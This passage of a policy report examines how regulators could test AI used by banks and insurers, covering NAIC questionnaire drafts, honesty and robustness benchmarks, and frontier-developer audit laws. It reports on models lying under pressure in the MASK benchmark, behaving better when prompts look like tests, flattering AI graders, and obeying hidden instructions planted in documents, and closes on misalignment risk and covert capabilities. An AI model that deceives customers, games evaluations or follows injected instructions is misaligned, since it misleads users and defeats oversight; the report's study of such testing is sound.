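Documents or a manager's description would satisfy every item in draft 5.0 under the rule applied earlier to the FDIC's procedures. Field 11 is the most debatable, since a conscientious company would probably include some results. The comparison is a little unfair to the NAIC, because the FDIC's procedures guide a whole examination, while the supplement mostly helps an examiner plan one. Regulators are supposed to use the answers to decide what further work to do. The NAIC's existing handbooks guide that work, and an examiner may well test a model at that stage.

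In Field 15, the insurer discusses any action taken against it over the model, such as a fine or an order to repay customers. These actions reflect judgments made outside the company. The information is valuable, but it comes late because a model may harm customers for years before anyone takes action.

Exhibit D lists 25 kinds of data that an insurer might use to build a model, including aerial photographs, social media, voice analysis, and age, gender and race. For each kind, the insurer explains how the model uses it and says whether it comes from the company or a vendor. An examiner who learns that the claims model uses voice recordings can ask why. The list alone can't show whether the model treats similar claimants differently, which would require comparing its decisions across groups.

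### False answers and unusual inputs

No item in draft 5.0 mentions false statements by generative AI. If a chatbot wrongly tells policyholders that they have flood cover, the most relevant questions are one about how the company finds errors and one in Exhibit C about accuracy. The insurer would answer the accuracy question for the chatbot only if the regulator had requested details of it. Yet the insurer could easily check the chatbot's answers against its own policies.

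The regulators had heard about this problem before they released the draft. At the June meeting, a lawyer listed monitoring for "bias and hallucinations" (confident but made-up answers) among practices that work well at insurers. At the August meeting, an analyst told them that generative AI can sound confident when it is wrong. At that meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance department also compared a chatbot that misleads customers with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes a company's claims records. He considered the chatbot's failure "fundamentally correctable" because a person at the insurer could step in with the right information.

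Stolyarov is right that the deleted records are worse for the company. But an employee can correct a false answer only after noticing it, and a customer who wrongly believes they have flood cover has no reason to check until a flood, when it is too late to buy any.

Field 9 of Exhibit C comes closest to addressing unusual inputs. It covers a model's limitations, including "data inputs outside the domain of the training data". The home insurer might write that it trained the claims model on fire and wind damage, so staff should not use it for earthquakes. An examiner would learn of the limitation from that answer, but not what the model does if an earthquake claim reaches it anyway. No item covers hostile inputs, such as a doctored photograph of a roof or a hidden instruction in a repair bill. Draft 5.0 uses "robust" to describe good governance, although the NAIC's 2020 principles included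 robust AI systems.

### How the complaint count disappeared

An early draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, included a direct question about results. Insurers were to report how many consumer complaints their AI systems had caused in the past 12 months, in total and in each area of the business, and to describe how they tracked those complaints.

AHIP, which represents health insurers, and the NAIC's consumer representatives, who speak for policyholders at its meetings, both commented on the burden or clarity of these requests. Regulators then "generally agreed to remove" the requests, according to their published replies, NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools*. The replies do not separate the two sets of comments, and the consumer representatives may have wanted the requests clarified rather than removed. One of them, Eric Ellsworth, suggested in December keeping complaints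 in the governance exhibit.

Item 3m of the checklist covers whether the company considers complaints about AI systems and whether these are "identified, tracked, and addressed". An insurer could answer with a page number whether it had ten such complaints or 10,000.

The complaint count also relied on the insurer to work out which complaints to include, because a policyholder whose claim is refused often doesn't know that a model was involved. An insurer that never investigated could truthfully report that it had identified no such complaints, and would look better than a careful competitor. But state insurance departments receive complaints directly, so a regulator could take the 50 most recent ones about refused claims, ask the insurer which involved a model, and read those files. NAIC staff said in December that regulators still wanted information on complaints, but that the questionnaire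 might not be the best place to collect it.

### Other edits between drafts

Several of the more detailed questions about testing and oversight are also missing from draft 5.0.

| Subject | Early draft | Draft 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | How the company verifies that a person is "consistently and meaningfully contributing to the decision" | Whether there is a human in the loop |
| Performance thresholds | How the company sets them, tests them and responds | No question |
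| How often the company tests | Separate questions for drift, bias, accuracy and high-risk models | General questions on testing and its frequency |
| Representative data | How far the data represent the people the model is used on | No question |
| Independent validation | No question | Whether the people who validate models are independent of developers |

The change to human review is probably the most damaging. An employee who approves 400 refusals a day with one click counts as a human in the loop, and the early draft would have required the insurer to explain how it knew the employee was contributing anything. A lawyer on the June panel cited a stricter standard in a Colorado law, which requires companies to designate a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions.

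The checklist's wording also became softer. In the early draft, the insurer identified the passage in its program that "ensures" AI systems are suitable for their intended use. Now it identifies one that "evaluates" whether they are. The program once had to ensure that the company tracked complaints and now has to consider them. The new verbs are arguably more realistic, since no policy document can ensure that a model is suitable, but they make the requirements easier to meet.

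In their replies, regulators say they considered specific comments from industry and made several edits to cut back the tool, but they do not say which comment led to each cut. The December minutes record some other changes more precisely. The Committee of Annuity Insurers, a trade group, proposed wording to clarify that Exhibit C relies on the company's own assessment of which systems are high-risk, and the working group accepted a version of it. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to limit the questions to direct effects on consumers. Ellsworth opposed a firm line between direct and indirect risks because one can turn into the other. Draft 5.0 counts only models with direct consumer impact or a material effect on finances.

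Regulators also refused some requests. The life insurers wanted to exclude systems that make no decisions, but regulators kept these systems in because they influence the people who decide. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, suggested replacing the counts in Exhibit A with yes/no questions. Virginia's Dan Bumpus objected that this would lose too much detail, and the counts stayed. The comments the NAIC collected on draft 2.0 included a request to eliminate Exhibit D, but regulators kept it too.

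In Draft 5.0, the NAIC shortened the questionnaire but also made some useful additions. Staff list new questions on explainability and on how insurers oversee vendors' models, and the request for an inventory is now explicit. Most of the additions concern what a company has and how it manages it, while the questions the NAIC removed would have made it harder for a company to rely on general statements.

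### The 12-state pilot

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire on insurers in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their officials met almost weekly and took training in data science and AI governance. By June, some states were reading answers to Exhibits A and B, at least one had moved on to Exhibit C, and others had not yet sent anything. Each state could change or add questions.

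Eight trade groups had objected to the plan in a joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC, and RAA, 2025). They complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but mandatory for companies, had no fixed end, and could lead to penalties. They wanted regulators to use the answers only to improve the questionnaire, and cited three earlier NAIC pilots in which companies took part voluntarily.

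The groups' concern about the quality of the evidence was reasonable, even though insurers have an obvious interest in avoiding penalties. A company that fears punishment will let its lawyers write the answers, and regulators will learn less about whether the questions work. A purely voluntary pilot would have its own flaw, because the insurers with the best records would be the most likely to volunteer. Barbara Richardson of Arizona suggested a sensible compromise in December. She agreed that participation should be optional but wanted to limit any protection from penalties to matters strictly related to the questionnaire.

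Regulators replied to broader complaints about burden by saying that the questionnaire was optional, that they could adapt it to each company, and that a shared set of questions would spare insurers very different inquiries in different states. They also wrote that "Nothing in the tool should be construed as required practice". Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), a trade account of the August meeting, adds that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

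All this is formally true, but a company would be unwise to rely on it. In the same replies, regulators describe the tools as the documentation they believe they will need for their reviews, so an insurer without it can expect further questions. Mondaq's guide for insurers, *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, calls a pilot request "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what examiners look at later.

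In August, Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, reported that some pilot states had used the questionnaire ad hoc, outside the usual examination process. The regulators had promised that it would be "not a tool in search of an exam" but part of examinations already planned.

Draft 5.0 does not explain how regulators should assess the answers. Examiners have no guidance on what error rate would be too high for the claims model, or how old a test can be before it stops counting. Without a standard, they will find it easier to notice a missing answer than a bad one.

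Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pilot revealed any unsafe systems, because insurers' answers are confidential. In June, Coral Manning of Wisconsin said the main areas for revision were unclear definitions, the language on materiality and the requests in Exhibit A. Those are problems with understanding the questions. Regulators have published much less about whether the answers were accurate. Checking even a few of them against the insurers' own test data would have been a good use of the pilot.

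At the June meeting, Ellsworth described another gap, which he called the "nobody home" issue. When several departments and vendors each run part of a process, a customer may be unable to reach anyone who understands all of it well enough to fix a mistake. He wanted to know whether companies test for accountability across systems. Draft 5.0 has a question on how the insurer assigns responsibility for governance, but the insurer could answer by naming a responsible executive, without showing that a customer can reach someone able to fix a mistake.

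### The same policy, different governance

AM Best, a credit-rating agency that specialises in insurers, gave regulators the clearest argument for looking beyond documents. Its analyst Edin Imsirovic told the August meeting that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern AI very differently in practice. He wanted evidence that controls change what a company does, and he considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

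| Area | Main questions in draft 5.0 | Evidence that Imsirovic would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What are the models for, and how risky does the company think they are? | Which decisions each system touches, and how much it can do on its own |
| Monitoring | How does the company monitor the model, and when did it last test it? | What the company did when monitoring found a problem |
| Human oversight | Is there a human in the loop? | An example of a person changing a result or stopping the process |
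| Vendors | How does the company govern and test vendors' systems? | Whether the company can see a vendor's change, test its effect, and stop the system or restore a safe version |

Imsirovic's example of a person changing a result is close to the "pattern of actual instances" that the 2011 bank guidance recommended and the OCC left off its form. Examples also have limits, since the home insurer could show the one refusal that an employee overturned and leave out the thousands that nobody read. An examiner should therefore choose which files to see and ask how often employees overturn the model's decisions.

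The analyst's evidence about insurers comes mostly from conversations, since AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance. He said that when companies are asked about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Regulators who ask whether there is one will probably get the same answer, which suggests that the wording on human review matters.

Imsirovic also gave a reason not to rely on the date of the last test. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested AI models on simulated cyberattacks. Their performance improved by 59%, without retraining, when they could use ten times as much computing power. An insurer could similarly give an AI claims agent new tools, wider permissions or more attempts at a task without changing the model inside it. The name and version in Exhibit C would stay the same, but the last test would have been run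 on a weaker system.

He also warned that many insurers may depend on the same vendors, so one fault could affect all of them while each company sees only its own exposure. Exhibits C and D record vendors' names. If states pooled the answers, they could learn which suppliers insurers use most, information no single insurer has, and test those products first. The NAIC's draft does not include a plan for this.

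### The fall 2026 meeting

The working group planned to release draft 5.0 for 30 days of comment in September and draft 6.0 for 14 days in October. It then planned to consider draft 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in November. The NAIC does not appear to have published draft 6.0 or 7.0 by early December, and it is unclear whether the supplement was adopted at the meeting. Later revisions may have closed some of the gaps in draft 5.0.

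States can question insurers about AI regardless of what the NAIC decides. The NAIC's pilot plan expressly left them free to take other action (NAIC, 2026). In November, California, one of the pilot states, announced its own survey of insurers, with answers due on 30 December. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), the survey covers how insurers use and govern AI, what vendors do and how AI affects operations. California's insurance department also invited consumers to a public workshop on 15 December, where it could hear about mistakes that insurers have not noticed or reported.

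## How honesty and robustness are tested

Neither the OCC's old questionnaire nor the insurance regulators' draft included a question about how many of a chatbot's answers were wrong. Researchers and testing companies already count false and inconsistent answers from large language models, the technology behind most chatbots. Their tests cover general knowledge and simple puzzles, not bank fees, but examiners could use the same methods.

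### Accuracy, ignorance and lies

Suppose a bank charges $30 for a transfer and its chatbot tells a customer that transfers are free. The chatbot might be using an outdated fee list, which would make the answer inaccurate but honest. It might have no information about the fee and produce a plausible answer anyway, which amounts to claiming knowledge it lacks. Or it might give the correct fee to anyone who asks directly, but say "free" to a customer who threatens to close their account, even though this contradicts the information it has.

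The customer loses $30 in every case, but the bank has to fix a different problem in each. A new fee list corrects the outdated answer. If the chatbot is guessing, the bank has to get it to answer "I don't know" instead. More facts won't help a chatbot that already has the right fee but states the wrong one under pressure.

Many tests of AI models measure only accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites SWE-bench, an influential programming test that gives a model no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for submitting a faulty fix. A developer that wants a high score on such a test has a reason to let its model guess.

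### The MASK benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets people compare models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, published one in March 2025 that separates lying from being wrong. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private. Each example concerns one fact, and the test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request to draft a press statement for an organisation with embarrassing figures.
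2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes/no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the answer as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. An evasive response does not, and neither does a case where the model has no consistent belief.

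The researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. They tested about 30 models, including these five:

| Model | Lied | Openly honest | Lied at least once in ten tries | Belief was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 48% | 42% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 63% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 21% | 67% | 72% |
| Grok 2 | 63% | 14% | 71% | 73% |
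| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 14% | 36% | 23% |

GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied much more often, so an accuracy test would have missed most of the difference between them. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least in the study, but in 73% of cases it was evasive or had no consistent belief, so its low rate of lying is weak evidence of honesty.

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more, partly because small models have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no consistent belief, the link between size and lying weakened, and on the ten-try measure it disappeared.

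The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86% of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true, and its replies matched the labels in 84% of cases.

The part of MASK most like a bank chatbot's situation gives the model the facts in its private instructions but encourages it to tell the user something else. A bank can create this pressure unintentionally through the instructions it writes, for example by telling the chatbot to do everything possible to stop customers leaving. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by only 12% and 9%, so an examiner who finds such an instruction in the bank's policy would still need to test the chatbot.

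MASK does not count omissions as lies, so a chatbot that praises the speed of a transfer and never mentions the fee would pass. If a chatbot calls the transfer free and says the same when asked neutrally, it would count as mistaken rather than lying, because the neutral question is the test's only way to find out what the model represents as true.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (December 2025) used it to test a way of making models more honest by adjusting their internal activity. Developers have replaced the models in the table several times since they were scored, so the scores are a poor guide to the models banks use now. The benchmark's method is still useful because an examiner can apply it to any chatbot whose instructions and facts are known.

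### How often models guess

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40, and model B on 2. Both respond "I don't know" to the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong guesses | 24 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Guess rate (wrong guesses as a share of the other 40) | 60% | 5% |
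| Share of the answers it gave that were wrong | 29% | 3% |

An examiner who asks only about accuracy will see no difference between models A and B. But a customer who gets an answer from model A has more than a one-in-four chance of being misled, compared with about one in 30 for model B.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes this guess rate under the name "hallucination rate". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. The models could not search for answers, and their instructions told them to answer only if confident. If *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of times the model declined to answer, the rate is:

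*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The leading models in fall 2026 differed about as much as models A and B. Artificial Analysis published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Guess rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October |
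| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November |

The company also publishes an overall score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Working back from that score gives about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions for Claude Opus 5.5, and 58 correct and about 5 wrong for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude would be a reasonable choice for a bank whose staff check every answer, since it gives them seven more correct answers per 100 questions. Carbon would be safer for customers who act on an answer without checking it.

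A developer can make a model guess less without teaching it many new facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly.

Guessing is different from deception. If a model invents the date of a treaty, it usually has no consistent answer for the invented date to contradict, so MASK would not count this as a lie. A confident guess is still dishonest in the weaker sense of claiming knowledge the model lacks. But the guess rate doesn't show how confidently the model worded its guesses. Graders record a question as "not attempted" only if the model gives no answer, so "possibly $25, but please check" would probably count as a wrong guess if the fee is $30. An examiner should therefore read some of the wrong answers as well as count them.

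A very low guess rate can also mean that a model is useless. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, an earlier version of the leaderboard, ranks the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B first with a rate of 1%. A useless model can also get a good overall score. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. An examiner needs to see the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers together.

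The choice of questions matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) combines four types of question that a model should decline to answer: those about invented things, events after its training ended, facts that are very hard to find, and a document it has not received. A bank could easily write its own versions, such as a question about fees on an account it has never offered.

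### Humanity's First Exam

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a robustness test has to repeat each question as well as vary its wording.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least three of four people answered it correctly. Each question has three variants that change names, word order or layout but require the same skill, for a total of 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models and calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

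| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Some of this drop is expected, because any system that makes mistakes will do worse over 16 tries than over one. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, so if its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right about 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). It actually scored 80.5%, which shows that its errors cluster on particular questions.

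Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. A single run would reveal an error of the first type if the test included that question, but it could easily miss one of the second type, so the tester has to repeat the question.

Rewording is just as important as repetition. In one group of four versions of a question about space and position, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models made 78 errors in 108 tries on that version, and 11 errors on the other three combined. A tester who wrote only one of those three would probably have passed most of the models. The models came from three competing developers, so a bank that compares two vendors' systems cannot assume that one system will catch the other's mistakes.

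About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Such errors could matter to an insurer whose software assesses photographs of damaged roofs. More reasoning time helped models much less with images than with text.

The results do not show how often these models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least one of several earlier models had failed. They also never tested people on all 16 tries. On a single try, individual people got 91% of the original questions right, lower than the best models' scores. A Google model graded the answers, which could have favoured Google, but an OpenAI model came first.

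The test includes no hostile inputs, so a bank that wants to know whether a hidden instruction in a letter could manipulate its system still needs red teaming. It also tests answers, whereas banks and insurers often use AI to make decisions. Artificial Analysis tests decisions with AA-Symmetry, which checks that a model's choice stays the same when the tester reorders or rewords the options, and changes appropriately when the tester negates the question. For example, a model that outputs "yes" when asked whether an insurer should pay a claim should not also output "yes" when asked whether the insurer should refuse it.

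### Why a good result may not last

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues avoided silly or obviously fictional examples and stock names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which can suggest that nobody will act on the answer. An examiner could similarly test a chatbot with questions from real customer messages, spelling mistakes included, and compare the results with a sample of ordinary conversations. If the chatbot does much better on the test than with customers, the examiner should give the test less weight. Conventional loan models don't have this problem because they apply the same formula to every applicant.

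The result also depends on the model's effort setting. At low effort, which uses less computing time, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 tries for 74.3% of question groups instead of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings, so an examiner cannot assume that low effort reduces every model's score by the same amount. A bank has good reason to run a busy chatbot at low effort, which is cheaper and faster. If it does, a test at the highest setting would not measure the system its customers use.

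Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve and developers learn the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the 16-try measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy or were already public. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of its main index. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests.

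A supervisor could also keep its questions secret until the examination, give them to the bank afterwards so it can dispute the result, and write new ones for the next visit.

A vendor's update can make even a recent test result obsolete. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the evaluation could not include the older model. A company that had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and changed nothing in its own software could have ended up using a model it had never tested.

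Updates can also improve one property and worsen another. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's First Exam, but its guess rate was nine points higher. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google replaced Argon with Neon in its Gemini app in November. Neon is more consistent than Argon on Humanity's First Exam, but users of the app can't infer from Argon's 4% guess rate how often Neon guesses.

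### Two checklist items rewritten

An examiner could turn a yes/no item into a request for results by specifying a sample, a threshold and a rerun. The table shows examples for a bank that uses a customer chatbot and a language model that reads loan applicants' letters and places each one in a risk band. The requests and numbers are illustrations written for this report, not taken from any supervisor. The robustness item comes from the OCC's withdrawn questionnaire, and the honesty item is invented.

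| | Honesty of the chatbot | Robustness of the letter reader |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no item | Does the bank monitor its chatbot for false answers? | Does model testing include … demonstrating that the model is robust and stable? |
| Sample | 300 questions about fees and accounts, which the examiner draws at random from last quarter's chats; 50 questions that the chatbot cannot know the answer to; 50 questions asked twice, once neutrally and once by a customer who threatens to leave | 50 past letters of the examiner's choice, each in four wordings with the same facts and run four times; 20 letters with hidden instructions |
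| Threshold | Of the 300, at most 3 wrong and 30 declined; of the 50 unanswerable questions, at most 2 answered as if known; no correct neutral answer contradicted under pressure | The right risk band on all 16 runs for at least 47 of the 50 letters; no hidden instruction changes the band |
| Rerun | The examiner puts 30 new questions to the live chatbot; the bank repeats the full test after any change to the model, settings, instructions or fee list | The examiner rewords 10 more letters and runs them; the bank repeats the full test after any change to the model, settings or instructions |

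The honesty request covers accuracy, admitting ignorance and lying separately, so a failure also shows the bank what to fix. The bank runs the tests for both requests, and the examiner reruns some of them, which adds a small set of results that the examiner has checked. The bank can check the chatbot's answers against its own fee list, which is much easier than sampling for money laundering.

The thresholds are debatable. With a limit of three errors in 300 answers, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would almost never pass. One that is wrong 1% of the time would fail by chance about a third of the time, so a bank could fairly ask for a second sample. Even 1% may be too high for a busy service, since a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month would give 1,000 wrong answers. Supervisors would have to decide how many wrong answers are tolerable, which they can avoid doing if they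 only ask a yes/no question.

### Cost and gaming

Most of the cost would be staff time. The chatbot test produces 450 answers, which would take one person about 23 hours to mark at three minutes each. Rewording 50 letters three times would take 25 hours at ten minutes per version, and an experienced lender might need another 13 hours to decide the right risk bands. With the hidden instructions, the total is just under 65 hours. Computing costs should be small by comparison. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the company spent $3,013.30 running that model through all nine tests in its main index.

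A large bank can manage that, but it is a burden for a community bank with two people working on models, especially if its vendor changes the model every few months. Such a bank could run a fixed set of 50 questions after each update and save the full test for major changes. The vendor could also run the robustness test once for all its customers, although each bank would still need to test the model with its own fees and instructions.

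A bank could game these requests in several ways. It could make the chatbot decline every difficult question, which is why the threshold limits declined answers as well as wrong ones. It could raise the effort setting for the test and lower it afterwards, so the examiner should put the new questions through the same channel that customers use. It could also run the test five times and report only the best result, so the examiner could ask for the log of every run.

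Using another AI model to mark the answers would save time but give the bank another way to game the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. The examiner can check for the problem by marking 30 answers by hand.

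The letter reader could pass a consistency test by putting every applicant in the same band, so the threshold also requires the band to be correct. This requirement is the easiest part of the request to manipulate, because the bank's own lender decides which band is correct and could make that decision after seeing the model's output. The examiner should collect the lender's decisions before the bank runs the test.

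Some preparation would be welcome. A bank that responds to the honesty request by loading its complete fee list into the chatbot and checking every entry will do better on the test and give its customers better answers.

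## Audits and outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Banks and insurers get most of their language models from a small number of companies, called frontier developers because they build the most capable models. These companies do not yet face routine government examinations as banks do. Some laws require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an auditor to check its compliance. Some developers also let outside researchers judge how dangerous their models are.

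### Four sets of written duties

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The three laws are very similar except for the Illinois audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out, the laws effectively cover any major frontier developer in the world, because its models are available in these states.

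The European Union's rules are in its AI Act and in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
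| Company publishes | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | No audit | No audit | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
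| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company | The company, but regulators can challenge it |

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded the signed law, lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will apply, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Legislators defined catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon. But they did not set the thresholds for a model's abilities. The company "describes how" it approaches each subject and must then do what it described.

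A bank's examiners write the questions and the bank writes the answers. A frontier developer in these states in effect writes both.

The EU code is more demanding in places. A company that signs it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to assess four named dangers, including loss of control over the model. It sends regulators a report, generally before release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The company's safeguards must withstand hostile users, which the OCC's questionnaire and the insurance regulators' draft don't cover. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Act also allows regulators to evaluate a model themselves, so examiners in Europe have a legal way to check the results.

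New York put its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff may naturally borrow questions from bank examinations.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

Legislators in California and New York considered audits but left them out of the final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In Illinois, a developer will have to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, according to Wilson Sonsini's summary of the signed law. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

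Suppose a developer's framework says, "Before release, we assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and our safety committee reviews the findings." The auditor asks for the assessment and the committee's minutes. If both exist, the company has complied, even if the assessment consisted of ten easy questions.

Now suppose the company had promised to run a trial with at least 100 people, and to withhold the model if participants using it did much better than those with only a search engine. The auditor could count the participants, read the scores and check whether the company released the model anyway. The company could fail this test, even though it would still run the test itself.

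The law gives the company a reason to prefer a vague promise, which lets it avoid both fines and a public finding that it broke its word. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small, since even the smallest company covered earns $1 million in less than a day. The public finding could do much more harm by driving away customers and damaging the company's reputation.

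Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the framework a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on the models that Anthropic uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right. A company that doesn't know what next year's models will do has good reason to avoid rigid promises, but an auditor can check a flexible promise only loosely.

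The company's freedom to be vague has some limits. Its framework is public, so critics can compare it with competitors' frameworks, and the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a company whose processes work as intended can still approve a dangerous model, just as JPMorgan's reviewers approved the bank's faulty value-at-risk model.

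In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power over safety. The engrossed text does not require the auditor to test any model. The company then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends the same version to the state. If the attorney general asks for access, the company may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the state could know less than the auditor the company hired.

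As of early December 2026, Illinois does not appear to have published audit criteria or questions. The bill refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how accountants should gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how to judge the quality of a test for biological risk. The first auditors will probably have to write their own questions, and the developers who hire them will be able to choose among firms that ask different ones.

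The bill covers honesty only in extreme cases. A developer must report an incident in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot that misquotes a bank's fees is far outside the bill's scope.

### METR's October review

An auditor in Illinois will ask whether a company did what it promised, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asks how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. In October 2026, METR published its opinion of one part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models as of mid-July.

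That part deals with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from it was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches this conclusion through eight claims, which fall into four groups:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
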